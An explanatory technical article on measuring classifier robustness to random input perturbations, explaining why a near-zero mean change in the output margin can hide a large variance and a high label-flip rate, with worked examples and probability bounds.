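# Mean change and variance of output change under random perturbations: what a near-zero average shift shows about a classifier's robustness

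## What is measured when an input is perturbed at random?

Robustness is a model's ability to keep its predictions stable when its input changes in small ways that ought not to matter. Cameras add grain to photographs and people mistype questions, so a model that does well on clean test data can still behave erratically in use. A common check is to change an input slightly at random, many times over, and record the change in the model's output each time. The average change can be near zero because the model barely reacts, or because it reacts strongly in opposite directions and the changes cancel out. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs a measure of spread, usually the variance, and has to specify what is being averaged over.

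### From scores to a label

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each of a fixed set of classes and outputs the class with the highest score as its label. Suppose an image classifier gives "cat" a score of 7, "dog" 5 and "fox" 1. It labels the image "cat". The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score among the other classes, which here is 7 − 5 = 2. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) defines the margin of a clean image this way.

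After the image changes, the margin is still measured for the class that won on the clean input. If the score for "cat" drops to 6 and the score for "dog" climbs to 6.5, the margin is −0.5 and the label has become "dog". The label therefore stays the same while the margin is positive and changes when it becomes negative.

Language models fit the same scheme when they choose among fixed answers. In a multiple-choice test, the options are the classes, and the model's answer is the option it scores highest. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) read these scores directly on tasks where the first token the model generates determines the answer.

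Some studies track the probability of the winning class instead of the margin. Kalita and Singh point out that this probability does not change if one class replaces another at the same level of confidence. The margin always changes in such a switch, so "output" here means the margin unless stated otherwise.

### What counts as a random perturbation

A random perturbation is a change to the input drawn from a stated distribution, without regard to its effect on the model. For images, the standard choice is Gaussian noise. The tester adds to each pixel value an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. Other choices include slight blur, brightness changes and small rotations. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a widely used test set from such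 changes and contrasted them with adversarial perturbations, which an attacker tailors to a specific classifier.

Any result depends on the noise distribution. A model that is steady at σ = 0.05 may not be steady at σ = 0.5, and the same noise can be small relative to one dataset and large relative to another. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) scale the noise to the natural spread of each numerical feature. They leave categorical features such as gender unchanged, because altering one would create a different record.

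Testers can't add a small number such as 0.05 to a word, so they perturb text with random edits. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) sorts these into changes to words (typos, extra spaces, split or merged words), padding at the start and end of the prompt, added context such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrase. The IBM software library described in *perturber* (Tran, 2026) offers 68 such edits. In one of Tran's examples, a model correctly picked wind as "not a form of precipitation" but switched to snow when "of" became "off" in the question. In another, doubling the spaces changed the answer to "Which of these objects is opaque?" from a brick wall to stained glass windows. Tran chose these cases because the answer flipped, so they show that such flips happen but not how often.

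Whether an edit is harmless has to be checked, because an edit may alter the question and make a different answer correct. Romanou and colleagues had a language model judge samples of every kind of edit, and three expert annotators checked the riskiest kinds; 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the information needed to answer. In Tran's check, on a corpus of only six texts, the judge found the meaning unchanged in all the formatting edits but in only 74% of the word-level ones.

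An input's neighbourhood is the set of all its perturbed versions, each weighted by its probability. The quantities that follow describe how the margin behaves across this neighbourhood.

### The output change and four ways to summarise it

The signed output change, Δ, is the margin on the perturbed input minus the margin on the clean input, m. The label is more secure when Δ is positive and closer to changing when Δ is negative. It flips when m + Δ falls below zero.

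The mean change is the average of Δ over the neighbourhood:

μ = E[Δ]

where E stands for that average. When μ is not zero, Zhou and colleagues call it "perturbation-induced bias". The variance is the average squared distance of Δ from its mean:

s² = E[(Δ − μ)²]

The standard deviation s, the square root of the variance, is in the same units as the margin, so the two are easier to compare. Zhou and colleagues define the same pair for each example, but they measure the margin from the correct class rather than the predicted one and rescale it to a distance.

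The mean absolute change, E|Δ|, is the average size of the change, regardless of sign. The flip probability is the chance that m + Δ < 0. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, use its complement, the probability that the label stays the same. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) interprets that probability as the long-run share of random perturbations of one input that preserve the label.

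A short identity ties the mean to the variance. Split each change into the mean and a deviation, Δ = μ + (Δ − μ), then square it and average. The cross term is 2μ times the average deviation, and deviations from a mean average to zero, which leaves

E[Δ²] = μ² + s²

The mean squared change is the sum of μ², the square of the mean change, and the variance of the change. If μ is near zero, nearly all of the mean squared change is variance, but the size of that variance cannot be inferred from μ. Levene and Harris average the squared difference between clean and perturbed outputs over a data set, so their measure combines the two terms without separating them.

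If a model is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input, the variance of the change equals the variance of the perturbed output. This is because the clean margin m is a fixed number, and subtracting a fixed number from a set of values does not change their spread. A tester who knows which class won on the clean input can therefore estimate s² from the perturbed outputs alone, but also needs the value of m to estimate μ.

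Even a deterministic classifier can give different outputs for the same text if its technical settings change. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and ran each on identical text under different settings. Repeating a run with every setting unchanged reproduced the scores to the last bit. Changing only the padded length (the length to which texts in a batch are filled out) altered about 10% of the predicted labels. Changing the shape of the batch altered no labels at full numerical precision, but at reduced precision it shifted predicted probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points. Clean and perturbed inputs therefore have to run under the same settings, or Δ will include changes that the perturbation did not cause. With text, the perturbation itself can change the padding, because a doubled space or a typo often adds tokens, the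 word-pieces a language model processes.

### A case with five changes

For example, an input could have a clean margin of 2 and a neighbourhood of five equally likely perturbations, which change the margin by +3, −3, +1, −1 and 0.

| Change Δ | Size of change | Squared change | New margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 3 | 9 | 5 | kept |
| −3 | 3 | 9 | −1 | flipped |
| +1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | kept |
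| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | kept |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | kept |
| **Average** | **1.6** | **4** | **2** | **one flip in five** |

The five changes sum to zero, so μ = 0 and the average margin after perturbation equals the clean margin. The other measures show that the perturbations do affect the model. The mean absolute change is 8/5 = 1.6, most of the clean margin. The variance is 20/5 = 4, so the standard deviation is 2, equal to the clean margin. The flip probability is 0.2, which depends on the clean margin as well as on the changes. With a clean margin of 4, the same five changes would flip nothing.

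The summaries lead to different conclusions because they measure different things. The mean measures whether random perturbations shift the margin in one direction on average, and the variance measures how widely the margin scatters between draws. The flip probability is how often a random draw changes the label. A worst-case test checks whether any perturbation within a size limit changes the label, however unlikely a random draw is to find it. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that most robustness research has addressed the worst case. Han and colleagues illustrate what that leaves out with two inputs, one that keeps its label in 99% of its surroundings and another that keeps it in only 1%. Both fail a worst-case test, although ordinary noise would almost never change the first input's label and would nearly always change the second's.

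### One input, many inputs, or both

In the five-change case, every average is over perturbations of a single input, so μ is specific to that input. Published figures often average over something else, and authors do not always say what. A tester can apply the same perturbation, such as one misspelling or noise pattern, to every input in a test set and average over the inputs. The change in a benchmark score under one kind of edit is close to this average. A tester can also average over both inputs and perturbations.

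Two hypothetical models show how much the choice matters. Each receives two inputs, A and B, under two perturbations. In Model 1, both perturbations raise the margin of A by 1 and lower the margin of B by 1. In Model 2, the first perturbation raises both margins by 1 and the second lowers both by 1.

| Mean change | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Over perturbations, for input A and for input B | +1 and −1 | 0 and 0 |
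| Over inputs, for perturbation 1 and for perturbation 2 | 0 and 0 | +1 and −1 |
| Over both | 0 | 0 |

Both models have an overall mean of zero and an overall variance of 1. But Model 1's response to each input is perfectly predictable, while Model 2's margins change with every draw and show no consistent response to either input.

The law of total variance separates the two cases. It states that the overall variance equals the variance between the inputs' means plus the average variance within an input. The split is 1 + 0 for Model 1 and 0 + 1 for Model 2. Romanou and colleagues apply the same law to answers marked right or wrong. The between-question part then reflects that some questions are consistently harder than others, and the within-question part reflects answers that change between right and wrong as the wording changes. They ran each prompt once, so the within-question part also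 includes any randomness in how the model generates its answer, and they treat that part as an upper bound on the effect of the edits. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) isolates this randomness by asking a model the same question repeatedly, and separates it from the noise that comes from using a finite sample of questions.

Flip probabilities raise the same difficulty. Hendrycks and Dietterich, who introduced the term for their benchmark, compare each noisy image with its clean original, count the changed labels, and divide by the number of comparisons across all images. A result of 5% could mean that every image flips on one draw in twenty, or that one image in twenty flips on every draw. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) finds a similar ambiguity in "probabilistic robustness", whose meaning depends on what an author treats as random. Some authors treat the pair of input and correct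 label as random. Below, μ, s² and the flip probability refer to a single input unless the text names a wider average.

### The running example

Five changes are enough to define the terms, but a real image has thousands of pixels and noise touches all of them at once. The running example is a classifier with two classes and an input of 10,000 coordinates, which one can picture as a greyscale image 100 pixels wide and 100 high. Its margin is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

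m(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀ + b

Some weights are 0.2 and the rest are −0.2. The clean margin is 2. The perturbation adds independent Gaussian noise εⱼ to each pixel, with mean zero and noise level σ = 0.05. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is a twentieth of the range. The example ignores that real pixel values cannot leave this range.

When the clean margin is subtracted from the perturbed one, the constant and the original pixel values drop out, and only the noise remains:

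Δ = w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀ε₁₀₀₀₀

Changing a single pixel by 0.05 moves the margin by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, which is 1/200 of the distance needed to flip the prediction.

The calculation is simpler with only two classes. With more, the runner-up can change from draw to draw, and a draw that moves the input across the boundaries with two rival classes must be counted only once. Han and colleagues solve this problem for linear models in general. They also tried treating deep networks, which are not linear, as linear around each input, and their estimates of how often the label stays the same were more accurate at lower noise levels.

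## Why can the mean change be near zero when single changes are large?

In the running example, the output change is a weighted sum of 10,000 noise values. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and each noise value averages to zero, so

μ = w₁E[ε₁] + w₂E[ε₂] + … + w₁₀₀₀₀E[ε₁₀₀₀₀] = 0

The mean change is exactly zero whatever the weights are. Multiplying them all by 100 would make the classifier a hundred times as sensitive to noise without affecting the mean change. The noise does not have to be Gaussian, as long as it averages to zero in every pixel.

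The variance does depend on the weights, because squaring removes their signs. When the noise values are independent, the variances of the terms add up. The term wⱼεⱼ has variance wⱼ²σ², which gives

s² = σ²(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₁₀₀₀₀²) = σ²‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Here the sum is 10,000 × 0.04 = 400, so the length is 20 and s = 0.05 × 20 = 1, half the clean margin. About one draw in three moves the margin by more than 1.

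The changes cancel in two ways. Within a single draw, some pixels raise the margin and others lower it. A typical pixel changes the margin by 0.01, so 10,000 pixels all changing it in the same direction would change it by 100. With random signs, these changes mostly cancel. The typical size of a sum of n such independent terms grows with the square root of n, so the total is about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. This total is positive as often as negative, so its average over many draws is near zero.

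### Adding curvature

The margin of a deep network is not linear in the input. Close to the clean input, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the change by a slope term and a curvature term:

Δ ≈ aᵀε + ½εᵀHε

The gradient a contains the slope of the margin in each pixel, and aᵀε is a weighted sum, as before. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry Hⱼₖ is the rate at which the slope in pixel j changes as pixel k changes. The term εᵀHε is the sum of Hⱼₖεⱼεₖ over all pairs of pixels.

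For the mean, the slope term drops out as in the linear case. In the curvature term, the product of two different noise values averages to zero because they are independent, while the square of a single noise value averages to σ². Only the diagonal entries of H survive. Their sum is the trace, tr H, so

μ ≈ ½σ² tr H

The variance of the curvature term takes one more step, which *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) sets out in a short proof. Rotate the coordinate axes until H has entries only on its diagonal, and call these h₁, h₂ and so on. They are the curvatures along the new axes. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every pixel has the same distribution after the rotation, so the curvature term becomes

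½σ²(h₁z₁² + h₂z₂² + …)

where each z is an independent standard normal value. The square of such a value has variance 2. The variance of the whole term is therefore ¼σ⁴ × 2 × (h₁² + h₂² + …), or ½σ⁴‖H‖²_F, where ‖H‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries of H. Rotation leaves that sum unchanged.

The slope term and the curvature term are uncorrelated. Their product contains three noise values, so it changes sign when all the noise changes sign, and its average is zero. The two variances then simply add:

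s² ≈ σ²‖a‖² + ½σ⁴‖H‖²_F

The mean change depends on net curvature, because the trace counts upward bends as positive and downward bends as negative. When the noise is small, the variance depends mainly on slope, because the curvature term (σ⁴) shrinks much faster than the slope term (σ²). A very steep margin can therefore have a mean change near zero if it has little curvature or if its upward and downward bends cancel.

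Both formulas are exact for Gaussian noise and a quadratic margin. For other margins, the Taylor series in *Recursive Bayesian Filters for Data Assimilation* (2009) also includes a variance term that multiplies slopes by third derivatives. This term is of the same order in σ as the curvature term, ½σ⁴‖H‖²_F, so only σ²‖a‖² is reliable at low noise, and the curvature term is one of several corrections to it.

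The shape of the noise distribution affects the variance of the output change but not its second-order mean. *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019) gives the variance of a quadratic form for independent noise of any shape, with an extra term that depends on the average fourth power of the noise. In an extreme case, each noise component is +σ or −σ with equal probability. Its square is always σ², so if H is diagonal, the curvature term shifts the output by the same amount on every draw and adds nothing to the variance.

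### Three versions of the running example

The linear classifier has slope but no curvature. Suppose now that the margin also bends downward slightly in every pixel, with a second derivative of −0.12:

m(x + ε) = 2 + w₁ε₁ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀ε₁₀₀₀₀ − 0.06(ε₁² + … + ε₁₀₀₀₀²)

The trace is 10,000 × (−0.12) = −1,200, so the mean change is ½ × 0.0025 × (−1,200) = −1.5, an average loss of three quarters of the clean margin. Yet the curvature adds a variance of only ½ × 0.05⁴ × 144 = 0.00045, or a standard deviation of about 0.02. Each pixel lowers the margin by 0.00015 on average, and these reductions add up over all 10,000 pixels, while the pixels' independent fluctuations mostly cancel.

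A third classifier has no slope at the clean input. Its margin has a curvature of 400 in one direction, −400 in another, and zero in all the others. The trace of the Hessian is therefore zero, and so is the mean change. The variance of the change is ½ × 0.05⁴ × (400² + 400²) = 1.

| Margin near the clean input | Slope length ‖a‖ | tr H | ‖H‖²_F | Mean change μ | Standard deviation s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
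| Linear | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Slope, with curvature −0.12 in every pixel | 20 | −1,200 | 144 | −1.5 | 1.0002 |
| No slope, curvatures +400 and −400 | 0 | 0 | 320,000 | 0 | 1 |

The linear classifier and the one with opposite curvatures have the same mean and variance for different reasons. The second has zero gradient at the clean input, so a tester who checks only that gradient would find the classifier flat.

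Weaker noise also makes the mean shift smaller relative to the standard deviation due to slope, because the shift grows with σ² and the standard deviation only with σ. In the example with curvature −0.12, the shift is 1.5 times the standard deviation at σ = 0.05. At σ = 0.01, the shift is −0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.2, a ratio of 0.3. In a test with very weak noise, the mean change will therefore tend to be small relative to the spread even when the margin has substantial net curvature.

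We only partly know how far curvatures offset each other in trained networks, because most available measurements are of the decision boundary, the surface on which two classes tie. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports that boundaries near natural images are flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, with a bias towards negative curvature. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured curvature at boundary points near 50 correctly classified images and found both signs at every point. The average was more negative in networks with ordinary training than in networks trained on adversarial examples. Mixed signs allow some cancellation, but the negative bias suggests that it is incomplete. However, the margin may curve differently at the clean input, which lies some distance from the boundary.

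### Networks with kinks, and larger noise

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. The scores of such a network are piecewise linear, so H is zero within each linear piece. The second-order formula therefore predicts a mean change of zero everywhere except at the kinks where pieces meet.

That prediction is exact as long as the noise does not switch any unit on or off. Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, used this property for "leaky" ReLUs, which output a hundredth of a negative input instead of zero. In their linear approximation, the mean output equals the clean output, and the variance is the squared slope length times the variance of the noise in one coordinate. They compared these formulas with 100,000 random draws on networks trained to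 reproduce mathematical operators. The predicted means and variances stayed accurate even under large perturbations, although the output distribution began to depart from the predicted bell shape. They attribute this accuracy to a tendency for errors in individual units to cancel as they pass through the layers. Adams and Venturi (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, extended the method to noise in the weights, but neither study tested classifiers.

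When noise switches a unit, the kink at its threshold acts like curvature concentrated at one point, which H does not capture. *Intrinsic uncertainties and where to find them* (2021) gives the exact mean and variance of a single ReLU's output under Gaussian input. If the clean input is at the threshold, noise with standard deviation σ raises the average output by σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, even though the second derivative is zero on either side. If the clean input is 3σ above the threshold, the average moves by only 0.0004σ. So a ReLU shifts the mean noticeably only when it is close to switching, and the shift is proportional to σ, not σ².

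Noise always raises a ReLU's average output, but a later layer may give that output a positive or a negative weight, so the contributions from many units can cancel or add up. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) likewise finds that, for steps in a network's weights rather than its inputs, the extra curvature from units switching on or off can be positive, negative or zero.

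Smoothing the network repairs the formula for the mean. Averaging a piecewise linear function over Gaussian noise rounds off its kinks, so the result has ordinary second derivatives, which *SmoothHess* (2023) uses to study how input features interact. For Gaussian noise, μ equals ½σ² times the trace of this smoothed Hessian, averaged over all noise variances from zero to σ². This is exact for both smooth and ReLU networks. Net curvature still determines the mean, but over the whole neighbourhood rather than only at the clean input.

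Recording class probabilities instead of scores adds another source of curvature, because softmax, the function that converts scores to probabilities, is curved. *TASTE* (2026) points out that in a ReLU network, softmax accounts for all the non-zero second derivatives of the probabilities. In the linear running example, the clean margin of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.881 for the winning class. Under noise, the mean margin remains 2 but the mean probability falls to about 0.845, so the mean change is zero for the margin and about −0.036 for the probability.

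The expansion becomes inaccurate under larger noise, even for smooth networks. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera, 2026) derives the same mean formula for random changes to a network's weights, along with the leading term of the variance, and checks both against simulation on a small smooth network. While the predicted variance of the output stayed below 0.003, the variance formula was usually within 2% and the mean formula within 17%. At a predicted variance of 0.1, the error exceeded 50%. Both formulas overestimated the true values because the network's output levelled off while the expansion kept growing. For input noise, Han and colleagues proved an error bound for their linear estimates that grows with the noise level and with the ratio of the greatest curvature to the slope.

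At any noise level, the Gaussian Poincaré inequality limits the variance of the output change to at most σ² times the average squared slope length over the neighbourhood. *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2026) applies this inequality in a different setting. In the example with curvatures of +400 and −400, the slope is zero at the clean input, but its average squared length nearby is 800. The limit is therefore 0.0025 × 800 = 2, and the actual variance is 1. The mean change gives no comparable limit, because it can be zero at any slope.

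### Symmetric noise cancels more than the slope

Gaussian noise is symmetric: a noise pattern ε and its reverse −ε are equally likely. This alone makes part of the output change vanish from the mean, with no need for an expansion. Write the change as the sum of an odd part, which reverses sign when the noise does, and an even part, which stays the same:

odd part = ½[Δ(ε) − Δ(−ε)]

even part = ½[Δ(ε) + Δ(−ε)]

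In the average, the odd part of the change at ε exactly cancels the odd part at −ε, so the mean change is the average of the even part alone. This holds for any function and any noise level, provided the averages exist. The odd part includes the slope term and every other term with an odd number of noise values.

The odd part of the change, which reverses sign when the perturbation does, can be arbitrarily large without affecting the mean if the noise is symmetric around zero. Suppose the margin rises by 5 when the noise in one particular pixel is positive and falls by 5 when it is negative. Every perturbation changes the margin by 5, but the mean change is zero because both signs are equally likely. If the clean margin is 2, half of all perturbations would flip the label.

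The variance includes the odd part in full. The product of an odd and an even function is odd, so it averages to zero, and

s² = average of (odd part)² + variance of the even part

A tester can separate the odd and even parts of the output change by running the model on each noise pattern ε and its negative −ε. Half the difference between the two changes is the odd part, and half their sum is the even part. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) describes image classifiers with a marked even response. A step either way along a direction of strong positive curvature raised the associated class's score above its rivals', and steps along directions of negative curvature had the opposite effect. These changes do not cancel when averaged over ε and −ε.

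A typing error has no opposite, so text has no equivalent of −ε. Random edits to a prompt can still have a mean effect near zero, but symmetry does not guarantee it. Zhou and colleagues found a non-zero mean shift in a large share of the internal features they examined in a language model.

### Cancellation across a test set

Shifts can also cancel when they are averaged over many inputs. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues tried to infer the strength of the weight noise by averaging the shifts in predicted probability over the data set and solving for the noise strength. This failed partly because, on tasks with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples, tr H was positive for some examples and negative for others, so the sum largely cancelled. They instead used the covariance between examples, which averaging does not cancel.

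The running example shows one way such opposite shifts can arise. Noise lowered the probability of the winning class from 0.881 to 0.845, so the probability of the other class rose from 0.119 to 0.155. If the positive class starts at 0.881 for half the test images and at 0.119 for the other half, the average shift in its probability is zero.

In some test designs the mean over inputs is zero for every possible model. Suppose a tester has a pool of paraphrases for each question, picks one at random as the clean version, and then swaps it for another from the same pool. Let X be the clean wording, X′ the replacement, Y the correct answer, and f(X, Y) any output calculated by the same rule for both wordings, such as the probability of the correct answer. Since X and X′ come from the same pool in the same way,

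E[f(X′, Y) − f(X, Y)] = E[f(X′, Y)] − E[f(X, Y)] = 0

The result follows from the test design and holds for an excellent model, an erratic one and one that guesses, so a zero mean is not evidence of robustness here. Accuracy is also an output of this kind, so its expected net change is zero too.

For example, a question might have two possible answers and two wordings. The model scores the correct answer 3 points above the wrong one with the first wording and 3 points below it with the second. If we are equally likely to start from either wording, swapping to the other changes the correct answer's lead by −6 half the time and by +6 half the time. The mean change is zero, though every swap reverses the model's answer.

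The argument requires the margin to be defined by the same rule for the clean and perturbed inputs, and the margin of the class predicted on the clean input is not. In the two-wording case, whichever answer wins under the clean wording has a margin of 3, which becomes −3 after the swap, so the change is −6 every time. This fall is built into the measurement because the class is chosen for winning under the clean wording, without regard to the replacement wording. Two testers can therefore run the same experiment and report different mean changes, 0 if they measure the margin of the correct answer and −6 if they measure that of the predicted answer.

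Most perturbation tests do not have this design, because their perturbed inputs differ as a group from the clean ones. Adding noise to clean photographs makes them grainier, and adding typing errors to edited questions makes them messier. The mean change can then show whether the model does worse on the perturbed inputs. The same is true when the clean version is always a benchmark's original wording and the replacement always comes from a language model. Mirroring photographs left to right fits the zero-mean argument if each scene is equally likely to enter the test set in either orientation.

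### When changes cannot cancel

Changes can cancel only if some raise the output and others lower it. If no perturbation can raise the output, no increase can offset a decrease, so the mean absolute change equals the magnitude of the mean change. A mean change of zero then implies that the change is zero on essentially every draw.

Some outputs change in only one direction. If the margin in the example with curvature −0.12 had no slope at the clean input, that input would be a local peak, and every perturbation would lower the margin, nearly always by close to 1.5. A more common example is an output that equals 1 if the label is the same as on the clean input and 0 otherwise. It starts at 1 and can only fall, so its mean change is exactly minus the flip probability.

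If perturbations can only move the output in one direction and the mean change is close to zero but not exactly zero, Markov's inequality limits how often large changes can occur. For a quantity that is never negative and has mean M, the chance that it is at or above a positive level t is at most M/t, because the draws at or above t contribute at least t times their share of all draws to the mean. If the output can only fall, this quantity is the size of the drop, so a mean change of −0.01 means that at most 2% of perturbations can lower the output by 0.5 or more.

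A ceiling has a similar effect on outputs that can move both ways. Suppose the winning class has a probability of 0.999 on the clean input. It can rise by at most 0.001, so offsetting a single drop of 0.5 takes at least 500 draws with the maximum rise. If the mean change is zero, the total probability of the other classes averages 0.001. A drop of 0.5 or more raises that total to at least 0.501. Because the total is never negative, Markov's inequality limits such drops to 0.001/0.501, or about 0.2%, of perturbations. Flips are also limited to 0.2%, because a class cannot lose first place while it holds more than half the probability.

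The limit weakens quickly as the clean probability falls:

| Clean probability | Largest possible rise | Largest share of draws with a drop of 0.5 or more, if the mean change is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 17% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 44% |

This limit is also sensitive to small errors in the mean. If the clean probability is 0.999 and the mean change is −0.01 rather than zero, the remainder averages 0.011 and the limit rises from 0.2% to 2.2%. A tester who can measure the mean only to within 0.01 cannot rule out the higher limit.

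Unlike a probability, the margin has no upper limit, and in the linear running example it can rise as far as it can fall. This is a reason to record probabilities alongside margins for confident predictions, because an increase in an already large margin barely changes the probability, while a fall large enough to threaten the label changes it noticeably.

An input whose probability is near 1 has little room to rise, but in an average over a test set, rises on other inputs can cancel its fall. Suppose ten inputs fall from 0.999 to 0.499 while ten others rise from 0.499 to 0.999. The mean change over all twenty is zero, but for the ten that started at 0.999 it is −0.5.

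## What does the variance say about whether the label changes?

Whether a given variance is enough to change the label depends on how far the margin is from zero. Doubling every score a classifier produces quadruples the variance of the output change. But every input, clean or perturbed, keeps the same highest-scoring class, so the flip probability stays the same.

With two classes and a normally distributed output change, a short formula combines the clean margin, the mean change and the standard deviation. The label flips when m + Δ < 0, which means Δ < −m. Subtracting μ from both sides and dividing by s gives (Δ − μ)/s < −(m + μ)/s. The left side is now a standard normal value, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so

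flip probability = Φ(−(m + μ)/s)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal value falls below z. The sum m + μ is the average margin after perturbation, and the flip probability depends only on how many standard deviations separate it from zero.

| Clean margin m | Mean change μ | Standard deviation s | (m + μ)/s | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 30.9% |
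| 2 | −1.5 | 0.1 | 5 | about 3 in ten million |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0.1 | −5 | all but about 3 in ten million |

The top row is the linear running example, where the formula is exact. Cutting the clean margin from 2 to 0.5 makes flips more than 13 times as frequent, although the mean and variance of the change are the same. The difference is even larger in the bottom two rows, where the variance is only 0.01. The average loss of 1.5 is less than a clean margin of 2 but more than a clean margin of 1, so the label almost never changes in the first case and almost always changes in the second.

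In the bottom row, more variance would make flips rarer. The average perturbed margin there is −0.5, so the label stays the same only if a draw is more than 0.5 above average. Raising s from 0.1 to 1 makes such draws more common and lowers the flip probability to 69%. As s grows, the flip probability approaches one half, from above if the average perturbed margin is negative and from below if it is positive. A normally distributed change with a mean of zero can therefore never flip a positive margin more than half the time.

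When the curvature in the running example is −0.12 in every pixel, the average loss of 1.5 raises the flip probability to 30.9%, the same as for a linear classifier with a clean margin of 0.5.

The flip probability depends on both the average margin and the spread, so controlling only the average controls it only partly. In *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019) trained image classifiers with a penalty on the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) of the network's mean output under Gaussian noise. This takes less computation than averaging the loss over many noisy copies of each image, and they reported robustness gains comparable to those from 3- to 21-fold augmentation with noisy data. But they note that, for the usual convex losses, the loss of the mean output is only a lower bound on the mean loss. For example, if noise moves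 a correct-class margin of 2 by +3 or −3 with equal probability, the standard logistic loss, ln(1 + e^−margin), is 0.13 at the average margin but averages 0.66 over the two outcomes.

### The same mean and variance, different flip rates

Unless we assume the output change is normally distributed, its mean and variance don't determine the flip probability. In the examples below, the change has mean 0 and variance 1, and the clean margin is 2.

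| Distribution of the change | Flip probability |
|---|---|
| +1 or −1, equally likely | 0 |
| +100 or −100, each with chance 0.00005, otherwise 0 | 0.005% |
| Normal | 2.3% |
| Running example with curvatures +400 and −400 | 3.1% |
| Just below −2 in almost 20% of draws, otherwise about +0.5 | almost 20% |

Changes of ±1 are frequent but never large enough to flip the label. Changes of ±100 are so rare that the variance is still 2 × 0.00005 × 100² = 1, and only the negative ones flip the label. The distribution in the bottom row puts as much probability as possible just past the boundary, and small rises everywhere else offset these falls.

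Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability that any quantity with a finite variance lies far from its mean. If Δ has mean μ and variance s², the probability that it lies at least t away from μ is at most s²/t². With s = 1 and t = 2, the limit is 25%. The inequality follows from applying Markov's inequality to (Δ − μ)², which is never negative and has mean s².

That limit covers rises as well as falls, and only falls can flip the label. Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's, is tighter. Write t for the average perturbed margin m + μ, which has to be positive here, and D = μ − Δ for the amount by which a draw falls short of the average. A flip requires D > t. Adding any constant c ≥ 0 to both sides and squaring gives (D + c)² > (t + c)². The left side averages s² + c², because D has mean 0 and variance s², so Markov's inequality limits the flip probability to (s² +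 c²)/(t + c)². This is smallest when c = s²/t, which gives

flip probability ≤ s²/(s² + (m + μ)²)

For m = 2, μ = 0 and s = 1, the limit is 20%. No tighter limit is possible from the mean and variance alone, as the bottom row of the table shows. If the distribution of the change has a single peak, the one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality lowers the limit to 8.9%.

A guarantee that holds for any distribution requires a larger average margin than one that assumes normality. With m = 2, μ = −1.5 and s = 0.1, Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of 3.8% on the flip probability, while the normal formula gives 3 in ten million. To guarantee a flip probability of at most 1%, the average perturbed margin has to be almost ten standard deviations above zero, compared with 2.3 if the distribution is normal.

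Zhou and colleagues use a bound of the Chebyshev type to cover a whole set of N inputs at once. If no input has a mean shift larger than C or a variance larger than V, then with probability at least 1 − φ every output change stays within

C + √(VN/φ)

The square root is about 4.5 for a single input with V = 1 and φ = 0.05, and about 45 for 100 inputs. C would remain even if V were zero, so they argue that a small variance does not make a model robust when the mean shift is large.

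A mean change of exactly zero does not limit the flip probability either, unless we know more about the distribution. Suppose noise lowers a clean margin of 2 by 2.1 in 99% of draws and raises it by 207.9 in the other 1%. The changes average to zero, yet the label flips 99% of the time. The standard deviation of the change is about 21, which at least shows that the clean margin is small by comparison.

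### When a normal shape is a fair assumption

We can expect the change Δ to be approximately normal for noisy images because, in a linear classifier, Δ is a weighted sum of thousands of independent noise values. By the central limit theorem, such a sum is roughly normal even if the individual values are not. Han and colleagues use Lyapunov's version of the theorem, which in effect requires that no small group of terms dominates the sum.

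The running example shows what the condition rules out. If the Gaussian noise is replaced with values of +0.05 or −0.05, equally likely in each pixel, the change is a sum of 10,000 terms of ±0.01, and the flip probability is 2.2% instead of 2.3%. If all the weight is then moved to one pixel, with w = 20 and the other weights zero, the weight vector has the same length, so the variance is still 1. But every change is now +1 or −1, and the label never flips.

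The assumption that output changes are normally distributed is harder to justify for random text edits. A typo or an extra space changes one or two tokens, so the output change is not a sum of thousands of small independent parts, and a few edits may account for most of the variance.

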